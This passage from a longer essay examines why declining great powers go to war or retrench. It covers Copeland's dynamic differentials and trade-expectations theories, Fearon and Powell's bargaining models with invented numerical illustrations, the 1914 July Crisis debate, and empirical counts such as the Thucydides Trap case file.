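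The epilogue does offer some answers. Each superpower could destroy the other, no third power was strong enough to upset the balance, and their allies were too dependent to drag them into a war. Both governments also believed that history was on their side, so neither panicked that time was running out, as states had before earlier hegemonic wars. That belief helps explain the calm of earlier decades but not the end of the Cold War, when Soviet leaders had good reason to think that time was against them. Nuclear weapons explain that period better. This explanation also fits Gilpin's own model, in which a state will not fight to change or keep an order if its losses from the war would exceed the value of the order.

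Gilpin was wary of relying on nuclear deterrence, which he considered untested because the superpowers had never clashed directly over a vital interest. He also saw that it might work against the leader. A rising state could use limited force to take one piece of territory or one source of supplies at a time, and the leader might let each go because none was worth a nuclear war.

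## When does Copeland expect the declining leader to strike first?

Gilpin thought that many declining leaders would find preventive war attractive, but he gave no rule for predicting which would fight. The political scientist Dale Copeland proposed one in *The Origins of Major War* (2000). He argued that whether a declining leader starts a major war depends mainly on how far it expects to fall and whether it can stop the fall. By "major war" he means an all-out war among the great powers that could destroy one or more of them.

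Copeland's dynamic differentials theory combines the present gap in military power with how governments expect it to change. He assumes that governments are rational, want security above all, and cannot be sure what other states will want in the future. A rising state therefore does better to wait. Copeland thinks this holds even if it wants prestige more than safety, because a later and easier victory would bring more prestige too. The strongest military power is the state with a reason to hurry, once it expects to decline. He finds this pattern in both world wars and in seven major wars before 1900.

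The strongest military power may not be the state that Organski would call the leader. Organski and Kugler saw Germany in 1914 as Britain's challenger, but Copeland looks at armies, and by that measure Germany was the leader. He cites an estimate by Kugler and William Domke that Germany was almost as powerful as Britain, Russia and France combined.

### Military, economic and potential power

Copeland expects the most danger from a state that leads in military power but trails in economic and potential power, because it cannot recover by spending more. Military power is the force a state can use now. Economic power is its current output, which pays for future forces. Potential power is the population, territory and raw materials that it could later turn into output.

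Suppose a leader has an economy of 100 units and spends 6 percent of it, or 6 units a year, on arms. Its rival has an economy of 150 units and spends 3 percent, or 4.5 units. The leader is ahead for now, but if the rival raises its share to 6 percent, it will spend 9 units, and the leader will need to spend 9 percent to keep up. If the sizes of the two economies were reversed, the leader could match a rival that spent 6 percent by spending only 4 percent.

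Copeland thinks major war becomes more likely when a leader believes its decline will be deep and inevitable. A leader with the smaller economy will see its decline as deep because the rival has so much unused strength, and as inevitable because no reform at home would make up the difference. Germany in 1914 fits mainly because of Russia's potential power. Germany was more industrialized, but Russia had three times its population and forty times its land, and French loans were paying for Russian railways.

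### One rival or several

In a system with several great powers, Copeland expects major war only if the declining state has a marked military superiority over each of the others. An attack on one great power may bring in the rest, and if they stay out, they will be fresh while the winner is exhausted. A state with 100 units of military power facing three rivals with 90 each could easily lose to any two of them.

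In a system with only two great powers, the attacker has no other strong state to worry about. Copeland therefore thinks a declining state may attack when it is only roughly equal to its rival, and sometimes when it has fallen to second place. His examples of wars between near equals are Sparta against Athens, Carthage against Rome, and France against the Habsburgs. Organski's followers could use the same wars as evidence that parity is dangerous. To choose between the theories, we need to know which side wanted the war, which is much harder to establish than the size of the two armies.

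### How hard a line to take

In Copeland's account, a declining leader's options, from softest to hardest, are to reassure the rival, build up arms and alliances, provoke a crisis, or start a war. Harder policies do more to stop the decline, but the leader has to weigh that benefit against making the rival more hostile and raising the risk of a war that neither side intended.

The invented figures below show how the best policy can change. Each policy carries some chance of an unintended war now and, if the leader avoids that, some chance that the rival will attack later, when it is stronger.

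| Policy | Unintended war now | Later attack, mild decline | Total risk, mild decline | Later attack, deep decline | Total risk, deep decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassure the rival | 1% | 10% | 11% | 40% | 41% |
| Build up arms and alliances | 5% | 5% | 10% | 25% | 29% |
| Provoke a crisis | 15% | 2% | 17% | 8% | 22% |

The leader is safest building up its arms and alliances if the decline is mild, and provoking a crisis if it is deep, even though the crisis is just as likely to escalate out of control in either case. The table also counts both wars as equally bad, but a war against a stronger rival would be worse, which makes the harder-line policies even more attractive.

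A leader that provokes a crisis for this reason accepts a 15 percent chance of an unwanted war to win concessions that will make it safer. On this reasoning, starting a war deliberately makes sense only if the leader thinks even a successful crisis would leave it in deep decline.

### Germany in July 1914

On June 28, 1914, a Bosnian Serb assassinated Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Germany promised to support Austria against Serbia, Russia backed Serbia, and France was Russia's ally. By early August they were all at war, and Britain had joined them.

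Copeland argues that German leaders wanted a general war from late June 1914 onward because they feared Russia's growth. He debated this with the historian Marc Trachtenberg in *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017). Trachtenberg agrees that fear of Russia shaped German policy, but thinks Germany wanted a local war against Serbia and risked a larger one. Copeland sets out the disagreement as two rankings of the possible outcomes, from best to worst for Germany.

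| Rank | Copeland's view | Trachtenberg's view, as Copeland reconstructs it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Continental war with Austria's support | War confined to the Balkans |
| 2 | War confined to the Balkans | Negotiated peace |
| 3 | Negotiated peace | No change |
| 4 | No change | Continental war with Austria's support |
| 5 | Continental war without Austria's support | Continental war without Austria's support |

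Copeland's argument implies that no concession over Serbia could have satisfied Germany, while Trachtenberg's implies that a deal was possible and both sides held out for too long.

Part of Copeland's evidence is Germany's restraint in the winter of 1912–13. During a war in the Balkans, Austria and Russia both kept forces mobilized on their common border, and Germany held Austria back. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, wrote that Russia could hardly stand by if Austria attacked Serbia, and that it would be a grave error to force a solution when conditions might soon improve. Copeland's explanation is that Germany still needed time to enlarge its army and finish work on the Kiel Canal. By July 1914 it was ready, and it urged Austria to attack. But the murder of the archduke had also given Austria a much stronger grievance, and Germany had more reason to fear for its main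 ally, so it could have changed its advice without having planned a general war.

Copeland also relies on the diary of Kurt Riezler, Bethmann's secretary. On July 6, Riezler recorded the chancellor's fear that the future belonged to Russia, "which grows and grows", and that action against Serbia could lead to a world war. Two days later Bethmann said that Germany could win if war came from the east, and that if no war came it would "still" have the prospect of splitting Russia from its partners. Copeland takes "still" to mean that this was Bethmann's second choice. One word is little evidence for that, because a chancellor taking a gamble might also list what he could gain from either result.

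The declaration of war on Russia on August 1 is better evidence. Russia had ordered general mobilization, but a settlement was still possible. Germany gave Russia twelve hours to back down and threatened only to mobilize. It then declared war, weeks before it expected to fight Russia. Bethmann had kept this plan from every senior general except Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of staff. Copeland concludes that Berlin wanted to stop Austria and Russia from reaching an agreement. The same day, the Kaiser heard that Britain might keep France neutral and wanted to halt the deployment in the west. Moltke protested, and complained that all they needed now was for Russia to back off as well. His complaint is strong evidence of what he wanted on August 1, but not of what Bethmann wanted in June.

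Trachtenberg has evidence from earlier in the crisis. According to a diary account of a July 5 meeting, German leaders thought Russia would stay out if Austria moved quickly. On July 18, the foreign secretary still hoped and believed that the conflict would stay local. On July 30, Bethmann told Prussian ministers that the governments had lost control. Moltke, who had pushed for war, wept as he predicted a world war. Their distress does not prove Copeland wrong, since people can dread a war and still prefer it to a worse one later. The early July records are a bigger problem for Copeland, because they suggest that Germany's leaders thought they might get only a local war.

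Trachtenberg cites two other historians, Hew Strachan and Thomas Otte, who deny that Bethmann was thinking of preventive war. *July Crisis*, in Reviews in History, reports that Otte also gives little weight to the Kaiser's warlike comments, treating them as emotional outbursts. Strachan and Otte's denial is hard to reconcile with Bethmann's admission in 1918 that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war", though by then he had reasons to present the decision as defensive.

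French generals sometimes sounded much like German ones. Edouard de Castelnau, the second-ranking officer in the French army, wrote on July 30 that France would never find a better occasion. If both sides thought it was better to fight now, Copeland's theory could not predict which would start the war. Copeland replies that the French believed war was coming anyway and wanted to be sure of fighting it alongside Russia. He says that if peace had been possible, they would have preferred to wait until about 1917, when Russia would have finished its railways and its military buildup. That distinction is valid, but Castelnau had also favored war in early 1913, long before it seemed unavoidable. The historian Stephen Schuker, who largely sides with Copeland, answers the objection better by arguing that in France and Russia such ideas were mostly confined to soldiers, who had little political power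 there.

Schuker doubts that Germany had good reason to be afraid, since its leaders had no intelligence that Russia would turn hostile once it had rearmed. The political scientist Robert Jervis finds their fears more reasonable. Copeland's theory requires only that a declining state be uncertain about its rival's intentions, and almost every declining state is. The theory therefore depends heavily on whether Germany's decline was deep and inevitable.

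The most damaging evidence on that point comes from the historian Niall Ferguson, whom Trachtenberg also cites. Germany was spending only about 3.5 percent of its national income on the military on the eve of the war. Ferguson thinks it could have afforded to keep up with its rivals, but its political institutions prevented the government from raising the money. Russia's size would still have been a problem in the long run, but the 1917 deadline that made the decision seem so urgent was partly the result of German domestic politics, which Copeland's theory leaves out.

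Lee (2006), in *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?*, explains differently why only some declining states fight. Lee studied twelve power shifts between 1860 and 1945 and argued that the declining state's military strategy was decisive. War is likely if that state plans to win by maneuver, moving rapidly to make the enemy collapse. The shift passes peacefully if the state expects to win only by attrition, or wearing the enemy down. Germany's 1914 plan to encircle the French army quickly fits Lee's account. The account fits less well with the private doubts of Moltke and some of his staff, who feared a long war and went ahead anyway.

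There is good evidence that fear of Russia made German leaders accept a much higher risk of general war, but weaker evidence for Copeland's claim that they preferred such a war from the start. His broader theory does not depend on that claim, because provoking a dangerous crisis is also one of the policies he expects from a state in deep decline.

### Cold War crises

Copeland thinks the same fear explains the main crises of the early Cold War, when there were only two great powers. He argues that the state that foresaw its own decline began each dangerous period. The United States took a harder line toward the Soviet Union in the summer of 1945, when it was far ahead, because its leaders worried about how much the Soviet Union could grow. Nikita Khrushchev was concerned about Soviet inferiority when he sent missiles to Cuba in 1962.

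These cases show that the theory applies widely, but also that it can easily be made to fit events after the fact. The United States was losing ground by one measure in 1945 and the Soviet Union by another in 1962. When two states compete in armies, missiles, output and population, each can usually find some measure on which it expects to fall behind. The theory is useful for prediction only if we can say in advance which measure a government will worry about.

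### Why the fear of being cut off matters

In a second book, published in 2015, Copeland looked at trade as a source of these fears. Liberal writers usually argue that trade prevents war because both sides would lose by fighting. Many realists, who think states care most about power and security, argue that trade makes a state vulnerable and so more likely to fight for control of what it needs. Copeland argues that either side can be right, depending on whether the state expects trade to continue.

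Copeland gives a simple example in his reply to reviews of his book, printed in *Economic Interdependence and War* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016). A state produces 100 units on its own and 110 if it trades. If its partner later cuts it off, it produces only 85, because its industries have come to rely on foreign supplies and markets. Copeland measures the state's dependence as the full 25-unit difference between 110 and 85.

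If the state thinks there is a chance *p* that trade will continue, its expected output is 110*p* + 85(1 − *p*), or 85 + 25*p*. If *p* is above 60 percent, it expects to do better than it would have done alone. If a war for secure supplies would leave it with 95 units, it would prefer war once *p* fell below 40 percent. This calculation does not depend on the current level of trade. Copeland thinks Germany traded heavily before 1914 but still expected others to shut it out.

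Patrick Shea, one of the reviewers, objects that a state could adapt after losing its trade and get back to 100 units. Copeland replies that its rivals would be growing in the meantime. If recovery took five years, they might have reached 115, 120 or 130 by then, and the state would have declined relative to all of them. Copeland thus answers Shea's point about recovery, but not his objection that Copeland assumes leaders care as much about the distant future as about the present. A government that mainly cares about the next few years might fight over a sudden loss of oil but not over a slow loss of markets.

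Copeland tested the theory on forty periods between 1790 and 1991. He found that trade mattered in thirty of them and that his theory explained at least part of what happened in twenty-six. The liberal argument did so in only three. Benjamin Fordham, another reviewer, points out that the sample consists of crises and wars and the years leading up to them. It leaves out long stretches of peace, such as relations between Britain and the United States after 1896, when trade may have prevented conflict, as liberals argue. Copeland also judged the cases himself and covered some of them in a few sentences. The count shows that fear of losing trade is a common motive in great-power conflicts, but it is weak evidence of how often that fear leads to conflict.

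### Denial can give a rising state a reason to hurry

Copeland's first theory predicts that a declining leader will start a war, whereas his second is mostly about a state that depends on others for trade, often the rising one. The two theories are compatible because a rising state that loses access to trade or technology can start to decline, and it then no longer has a reason to wait.

In the earlier example, the leader grows by 2 percent a year. If denial holds the rival's growth to 4 percent, the rival can still expect to overtake the leader, so it has a good reason to keep the peace. If denial cuts the rival's growth to 1 percent, the rival will fall from 60 percent of the leader's strength to 54 percent in ten years. Denial therefore reduces the leader's fears most when it slows the rival most, but this also gives the rival the most reason to fight soon. The rival may still hold back,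 because a weaker rival is less likely to win.

In the summer of 1941, the United States cut off Japan's oil. Japanese leaders tried three rounds of negotiation to get it restored, then turned decisively to war in late November, even though they thought they would probably lose. This is Copeland's best-known example of denial leading to an attack. By his own account, however, restoring the oil would not have kept the peace. Japan would have used it to attack the Soviet Union, which was already fighting for survival against Germany, and President Roosevelt kept the embargo for that reason. Japan would have gone to war with or without the oil, and the embargo mainly affected whom it attacked.

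In *A World Safe for Commerce* (2024), Copeland applies the argument to the United States and China. He warns against worsening the expectations of a rival whose economy is already in trouble, and recommends policies that make China more confident about future trade. The Independent Institute's review of the book notes that President Biden's May 2024 tariff announcement did the opposite. American export controls on advanced chips raise the same concern.

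In McAllister and colleagues, Richard Maass asks why a leader should trade at all if trade helps a rival catch up, since a leader that gains only leverage would have to use it against an ever stronger partner. Copeland answers that trade can secure the rival's cooperation for decades, and that the rival may stall for its own reasons before it overtakes the leader. He points to American trade with China from 1985 to 2010. Trading looks better the more likely the rival is to stall, and worse if the leader is sure it will be overtaken.

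The rival must also believe that the leader will keep trading. In 1972, President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger offered the Soviet Union a trade agreement. Copeland credits the offer with making Soviet leaders more cautious in Vietnam and more willing to let Washington manage the diplomacy after the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. Struggles in Congress and the Watergate scandal then kept the United States from delivering what it had offered. The Soviet Union increased its support for North Vietnam and sent forces and aid into several African countries. The commitment problem affects the leader as well as the rising state, because a president cannot guarantee what Congress or the next president will do.

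## When is striking better for the leader than bargaining or sharing?

Organski, Gilpin and Copeland give reasons why a state might want a war but say much less about why the two sides would not settle beforehand. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treats this failure to settle as the central puzzle about war. Fighting destroys things that both sides value, so some agreement should leave both better off than war would.

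In Fearon's example, two states dispute $100. A war costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum, so war is worth $30 to each. Both would do better with any split that gives each side more than $30. A deal is still possible when one side is stronger. If one state would win 70 percent of the time, war is worth $50 to it and $10 to the other, and both prefer any split between 50:50 and 90:10.

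Decline alone therefore does not explain preventive war. The rising state wants to avoid a war while it is weak, so it has a strong reason to offer the leader concessions now and more later. An explanation also has to identify what prevents such a deal.

### Why the two sides may fail to agree

Part of Fearon's answer is that governments hide what they know about their own strength and resolve. In February 1904, the Japanese chief of staff thought his country had an even chance of beating Russia, while Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and saw little need to compromise. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies. But the Russians would not have believed Japanese claims of strength, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have ruined the plan.

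The other part is the commitment problem, which can cause war even if neither side is hiding anything. In 1914, Russia might have liked to promise never to push so hard in the Balkans that it endangered Austria-Hungary. But once Russia was stronger, it would have been tempted to pursue a more aggressive policy, and Austria would have had to put up with it. Fearon thinks the promise was so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

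In this account, a declining leader strikes because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it expects no attack. Fearon's example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq would not have invaded the United States even if it had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, but controlling so much oil would have given it great bargaining power.

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argues that hidden information explains some wars poorly, because learning more about the other side can make war more likely. By the summer of 1939 the British government was much surer of what Hitler wanted, and it fought because it would not let him have it. Powell finds that bargaining breaks down when power shifts in a single period by more than the bargaining surplus, so the speed of the decline matters as well as its size. The surplus is what remains after each side has received as much as it could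 get by fighting.

### An illustration

The model below is invented to illustrate Fearon's reasoning. The leader and the rising state divide a stake of 1 in every period. The leader would win a war with probability *p* now and *p* − *D* from the next period onward. A war settles the division for good and reduces the leader's payoff by *c* in each period. The discount factor *d* is the value today of receiving 1 in the next period, so receiving 1 in every period is worth 1/(1 − *d*) in total.

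War now is worth (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *d*) to the leader. If it keeps the peace, the most it can get this period is the whole stake. After that, the rising state concedes only what the leader could gain by fighting, which is *p* − *D* − *c* per period, or nothing if that figure is negative. While it is positive, peace is worth at most 1 + *d*(*p* − *D* − *c*)/(1 − *d*), and the leader strikes if

*dD* > (1 − *d*)(1 − *p* + *c*).

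The declining leader strikes if the lasting loss from a weaker position is greater than the most that the rising state can add to the leader's share today.

If *p* is 0.7, *d* is 0.9 and *c* is 0.2, war is worth 0.5/0.1 = 5.0. When the shift *D* is 0.10, peace is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 0.4/0.1 = 4.6, so the leader strikes. When *D* is 0.05, peace is worth up to 5.05, so the leader bargains. With these values, the leader strikes if *D* is greater than about 0.056.

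The war at *D* = 0.10 is wasteful. If war also lowers the rising state's payoff by 0.2 per period, fighting is worth only 1.0 to it. It could instead give the leader the whole stake this period and 0.45 in each later period, which would satisfy the leader and leave the rising state with 4.95. But when the next period comes, the leader will settle for 0.40, so the rising state has no reason to give it the extra 0.05. Fearon notes that the leader has a similar problem, since it would not need to fight now if it could bind itself to fight later unless it received the full 0.45.

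Fearon accepts Levy's 1987 argument that the preventive motive rarely causes a war by itself. The case where *D* is 0.05 shows how it can combine with other causes. Peace is possible only if the rising state gives up at least 95 percent of the stake this period, which leaves it very little room for a mistake. If it thinks the leader is bluffing and offers 90 percent, peace is worth only 4.95 to the leader, and the leader attacks.

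### Slow decline, patience and the cost of war

The same decline can be peaceful if it comes slowly. Suppose the leader's chance of winning drops by 0.10 in two steps of 0.05. At each step the rising state can offer the leader enough to make waiting worthwhile, so the leader never strikes. With these numbers, the leader's chance of winning could fall all the way to zero in steps of 0.05, and the leader would never have a good reason to fight.

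Economic growth usually shifts power slowly. In the earlier example of economies of 100 and 60 units, the leader's share of their combined output falls by about 0.9 percentage points in the first year. Suppose that share is also its chance of winning, and *c* is still 0.2. A leader that discounts the future by 3 percent a year would strike only if its chance fell by more than about 1.8 points a year. At a discount rate of 1 percent, the threshold drops to about 0.6 points. A government that gives more weight to the distant future is thus more likely to start a preventive war. This supports Patrick Shea's complaint that much of Copeland's argument depends on how far ahead leaders look.

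The deterrent effect of a higher cost of war is partly offset by the leader's weaker position in later bargaining. With *D* at 0.10 and *c* at 0.4, war is worth only 3.0, but peace is worth even less, at 2.8, so the leader still attacks. Once *c* reaches 0.6, war is worth no more than 1.0. The leader can get that much by taking the whole stake this period and nothing afterward, so no shift, however large, justifies war. A rival that could retaliate with nuclear weapons would easily impose costs that high.

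Peace also costs money, since the leader has to keep paying for the forces that deter its rival. Powell shows that a state may attack to avoid this expense even if it is confident that deterrence would work. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried in a letter to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship.

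### When sharing beats both

Now suppose the leader can share some of its technology. Sharing gains the leader *g* in every period, separate from the stake, but adds *s* to the shift in power. Over all periods, the leader gains *g*/(1 − *d*) and loses *ds*/(1 − *d*), so sharing is better than withholding if *g* exceeds *ds*.

| The leader's policy | Total shift in power | Gain from sharing per period | Value to the leader |
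|---|---|---|---|
| Strike now | none | none | 5.00 |
| Withhold, slow rise | 0.05 | none | 5.05 |
| Withhold, fast rise | 0.10 | none | 4.60 |
| Share, small gain | 0.15 | 0.06 | 4.75 |
| Share, large gain | 0.15 | 0.10 | 5.15 |

With a gain of 0.06, sharing is better than withholding but worse than war. Sharing is the best policy only if the gain exceeds 0.085.

The worst case for the leader is when its technology spreads to the rival and the leader gets nothing in return. If the rival would have gained 0.05 by itself, and the leader's companies pass on enough know-how to add another 0.05, the leader switches from preferring a bargain to preferring war. Gilpin thought much of a leader's technology spreads in roughly this way.

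The large gain in the table also depends on the leader keeping *g* even if the two states later fight. Knowledge that the rival gave in exchange would meet this condition, but income from trade would not. If war would end the gain, a stronger rival could reduce the leader's share of the stake by the same amount, knowing that the leader would accept this rather than lose the income. The leader would then profit from sharing only in the first period, and sharing would be worth 4.25, less than withholding.

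### Who gets the better of the bargain

The calculation so far rests on the harsh assumption that the rising state takes everything it can from the next period onward. Powell instead assumes that the declining state makes the offers. In the illustration, where each side loses 0.2 by fighting, Powell's assumption raises the shift in power needed to justify a strike from 0.056 to about 0.46. If the two sides split the benefits of avoiding war equally, the figure is about 0.26.

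These differences are larger than any produced by plausible changes in the other numbers, except a change that makes war ruinous. A leader that expects to keep good allies and a strong position in negotiations has much less reason to attack than one that expects its rival to dictate terms. If Gilpin was right that a country's reputation outlasts its strength, a declining leader should get better terms for a while than the harsh version allows. Governments that start preventive wars may therefore be too pessimistic about diplomacy even when they are right about their decline.

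### Shifts the leader cannot see

Both states in the illustration know how large the shift will be. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out that most large, rapid shifts come from a state's decision to invest in its military, and that the other side may not see the investment. They find that if the investment is fully visible, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace prevails. In the illustration, a rising state that openly began a program to gain 0.10 would bring on a war worth 1.0 to it. Without the program, it could keep half the stake in every period, which is worth 5.0.

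A secret program could succeed before the leader had time to react, and a leader that knows this may attack on suspicion. Suppose the rising state hands over the whole stake this period, whether or not it has a program. The leader then does better to strike if it sees more than a 56 percent chance of a program that would produce a jump of 0.10. If it fears a jump of 0.30, a 19 percent chance is enough. The leader could easily attack a state that had no program. The rising state therefore has a strong interest in letting inspectors in, unless they would also reveal weaknesses that the leader could exploit.

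The leader may also be unsure what its rival wants. This uncertainty doesn't arise in the illustration, where every gain for one side is a loss for the other. *Hedging for Better Bets*, an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, considers rivals whose aims may be compatible with the leader's. A hostile rival has good reason to fake friendship if the leader rewards every friendly gesture with full trust. The rival gains less by faking if the leader continues some limited containment despite these gestures, so friendly behavior becomes better evidence of friendly aims. The article concludes that this evidence can be enough to prevent war even when the shift in power is large.

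### More than one rival

A leader with several rivals also has to think about what the others will do after a war with one of them. According to a well-known argument from economics, the leader should fight the first challenger even at a loss, because a concession would show the rest that it is weak. Treisman (2004), in *Rational Appeasement*, objects that fighting uses up the resources the leader needs to deter the others. Even a resolute leader would sometimes concede to save its strength, so a concession does not prove weakness.

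Treisman's model has two challengers, who do not know whether the leader is strong or weak. Suppose a fight means a loss of 1 unit, one fight halves what a strong leader can win in the next, and the challengers think there is an 80 percent chance that the leader is strong. Under Treisman's conditions, conceding to the first challenger can deter the second if each dispute is worth between 1 and 4 units. Fighting the first cannot reliably deter the second, however much the disputes are worth. Treisman thinks that selective concessions slowed the breakup of the British Empire, and that Spain under Philip IV sped up its decline by fighting for its reputation.

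This is a good argument for conceding to lesser rivals to save strength for the main one, but a weaker one for conceding to the main rival, because the first challenger in Treisman's model never returns with the strength it has gained. Treisman also accepts that conceding makes no sense against an enemy that could destroy the leader in a single round.

### Concessions that change the shift

Some concessions strengthen the rival, as sharing does. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Fearon suggests that Stalin's inability to commit to restraint may have contributed to a war that neither side wanted.

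Small concessions are less likely to lead to war than large ones. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which each transfer of territory slightly raises the rising state's chance of winning. The rising state asks for a little at a time, the leader just barely accepts each request, and they never fight. If war destroys a fraction *f* of the stake, Powell calculates that a single concession must raise the rising state's chance of winning by at least *f*/(1 − *f*) to make war certain. This threshold is 0.25 if war destroys a fifth of the stake. A leader that shares its technology piece by piece might avoid war and still lose most of its advantage.

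The rising state can also reduce the shift itself. In the old European balance of power, states that gained territory sometimes let others make matching gains, which gave those others less reason to attack. In the illustration, a rising state facing a shift of 0.10 could prevent war by giving up a little less than half of that shift. War is worth 1.0 to the rising state and the limited rise is worth about 5.0, so it has far more to gain from such a deal than the leader does. It is difficult to find a form of restraint that the rising state cannot quietly reverse, but ceding land is harder to reverse than a promise to train fewer engineers.

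Concessions by the leader may also slow the shift. Monteiro (2014), in *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, argues that the United States must accommodate China's economic growth if it wants to keep its military lead. This could work if a rival that is free to grow rich feels less need to turn its wealth into weapons. Suppose accommodation lowers the leader's payoff by 0.01 per period and cuts the shift from 0.10 to 0.04. Peace is then worth 5.04, and the leader no longer has a reason to strike. If the rival arms at the same pace anyway, peace is worth only 4.5, and accommodation leaves the leader worse off.

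## What have declining great powers actually done?

Formal models can show when a strike would make sense for a declining state, but not how often declining states have struck. Scholars' counts vary widely. War followed as few as 6 percent of the shifts in one set of cases and 83 percent in another. Most of that gap comes from what each scholar chose to count.

### How often declining states retrench

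In *Graceful Decline?*, MacDonald and Parent (2011) found eighteen cases of acute relative decline, which they define as a lasting drop in the ranking by output, among all great powers since 1870. In a policy brief for International Security, they report that the declining state retrenched in eleven to fifteen of these cases and that war broke out close to the change of rank in one to four.

The retrenchment was often mild. Over five years, the average non-declining great power increased its military personnel by 2.1 percent and its military spending by 8.4 percent. The average declining power cut its personnel by 0.8 percent but still raised its spending by 2.2 percent. Declining powers were 26 percent less likely than the average great power to start a dispute with another state. Those in steep decline signed about twice as many new alliance agreements as the average. States that declined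 faster retrenched more. Democracies retrenched about as readily as other states. Gilpin thought that declining powers seldom retrench, but part of this disagreement is about how large a cutback must be to count as retrenchment.

MacDonald and Parent also argue that retrenchment works. Six of the fifteen states that retrenched regained their old rank, and none of the three others did. But if retrenchment made no difference and the six recoveries fell at random among the eighteen cases, all six would still be among the fifteen that retrenched about 27 percent of the time. The evidence that retrenchment is common is much better than the evidence that it restores a state's position.

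Their 2018 book covers sixteen cases, down from eighteen. The Federalist's *The Case for Continuing Foreign Policy Retrenchment Post Trump* (2019) reports the book's finding that only two of the sixteen declining powers stuck to the status quo. But a few countries supply most of the cases. According to Defense One's *What Other Countries' Experience Tells America About Its Decline* (2018), Britain is the declining state in six of them and Germany the rising state in eight. The reviewer suspects that the results may reflect how Britain and Germany behaved more than how declining powers behave in general.

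The reviewer also argues that losing first place matters far more than slipping from third to fifth, because the leading state sets the rules. This is a serious problem for applying the findings to a leading state. The United States passed Britain in total output in the 1870s, and Zelikow points out that MacDonald and Parent record no American decline since then. So at most one of their cases, the peaceful American overtaking of Britain, can involve a leading economy losing first place.

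MacDonald and Parent's six detailed case studies cover Britain, France and Russia between the 1870s and the 1920s. Russia's recovery after its defeat by Japan and the revolution of 1905 is the most instructive. Russia gave up its ambitions in East Asia, settled its old rivalry with Britain and strengthened its alliance with France. Its national income eventually reached 97 percent of Britain's. MacDonald and Parent consider this retrenchment a success, although the reforms did not go far enough or last. Zelikow adds that Russian leaders, who had backed down in one Balkan crisis after another, now felt able to take a harder line, and that Russia's recovery fed the German fears behind the crisis of July 1914. A declining state that retrenches successfully becomes a rising one, which gives some other state a motive for preventive war.

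### Do rising states take advantage?

MacDonald and Parent found that rising states rarely treated declining ones as easy targets, although a leader may be reluctant to retrench because it expects its rival to exploit any sign of weakness. They also found that declining states tended to win the conflicts they started. This may partly reflect caution, since a state that avoids most fights can choose the ones it expects to win.

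Joshua Shifrinson asked why some rising states help a declining power while others try to push it out of the ranks of the great powers, which he calls predation. Shifrinson (2018), in *Rising States, Declining States, and the Future of U.S.-Chinese Relations*, argues that the rising state first considers whether the declining one could be useful to it. Four conditions make a declining state useful:

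- Other great powers threaten the rising state's growth.
- The declining state's location allows it to help against them.
- Its economy and armed forces could recover.
- Some people inside the declining state want to cooperate with the rising one.

The strength of the declining state's armed forces then affects how far the rising state goes. A rising state that wants to weaken a declining one will move slowly if the declining state can still hurt it. A rising state that wants to help has less reason to if the declining state is strong, because a strong state can look after itself and might drag its partner into a war.

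| | Declining state is still strong militarily | Declining state is weak militarily |
|---|---|---|
| Useful to the rising state | Limited support | Extensive support |
| Of little use | Slow, cautious predation | All-out predation |

The main cases in Shifrinson's book, *Rising Titans, Falling Giants*, are Britain after the Second World War and the Soviet Union in its last years. In 1945 and 1946, the United States haggled over loans to Britain and refused a formal alliance. After British military strength collapsed in early 1947, the United States gave Britain extensive help through the Marshall Plan and then NATO. The Soviet Union also courted Britain and offered it an alliance. The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted Britain's help against the other.

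The Soviet Union was of little use to the United States against other states. In the 1980s, while the Soviet army was still strong in central Europe, American leaders limited themselves to building up their own arms and seeking arms control agreements that favored their side. After the revolutions of 1989 wrecked the Soviet position there, the United States pressed for a reunified Germany inside NATO, helped the Soviet alliance system dissolve and began extending its own influence eastward.

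The same concession by a declining leader can therefore be safe with one rival and dangerous with another. Pulling troops back is risky if the rival has no other enemies and no use for the leader's help. Shifrinson's argument is compatible with MacDonald and Parent's more optimistic findings because most of the declining states they studied trimmed their forces but kept enough to fight with, whereas the Soviet Union in 1989 lost its whole military position in central Europe.

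The two cases are limited because the United States is a rising state in both, alongside the Soviet Union in Britain's case, and was already much stronger than the declining country. A rising state that has only just reached parity with the leader has more to fear from it and may be less generous. Rising states' motives are also not especially kind in this theory. *Not Necessarily Done When You've Won*, a review of the book in War on the Rocks, sums up its argument as being that a rising power does best to crush or at least weaken a declining peer if it can do so safely. Shifrinson (2020), in *Partnership or Predation?*, expects support mainly where the declining power can help offset threats from others.

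Shifrinson was fairly optimistic about China. It has Japan, Russia and India as neighbors, so it might one day want American help against one of them. He conceded that the United States would have to change its strategy drastically to benefit from this, since it was then organizing a coalition against China. If China outgrew its neighbors, he expected it to turn against the United States, but cautiously, because American forces would still be formidable.

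### Twelve wars in sixteen cases

The best-known count of power shifts is much bleaker. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists sixteen rivalries since the late fifteenth century in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and twelve of them ended in war. Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, calls the danger in such rivalries "Thucydides's Trap."

Scholars have no agreed measure of national power, so Allison's team relied on the judgment of leading historians about which states were rising and which were ruling. The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* explains that the team counted a conflict as a war if it killed at least 1,000 people a year. The team tried to include every case since 1500, which would avoid an unrepresentative sample.

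That defense works only if the list is complete. The list includes Germany's peaceful rise past Britain and France since the 1990s, but omits that China also peacefully overtook Britain, France, Russia and Japan. Adding those four cases lowers the rate of war from 75 percent to 60 percent. The reviewer for Defense One would instead drop the German case, because Germany, Britain and France all relied on the stronger United States for their security. That raises the rate to 80 percent.

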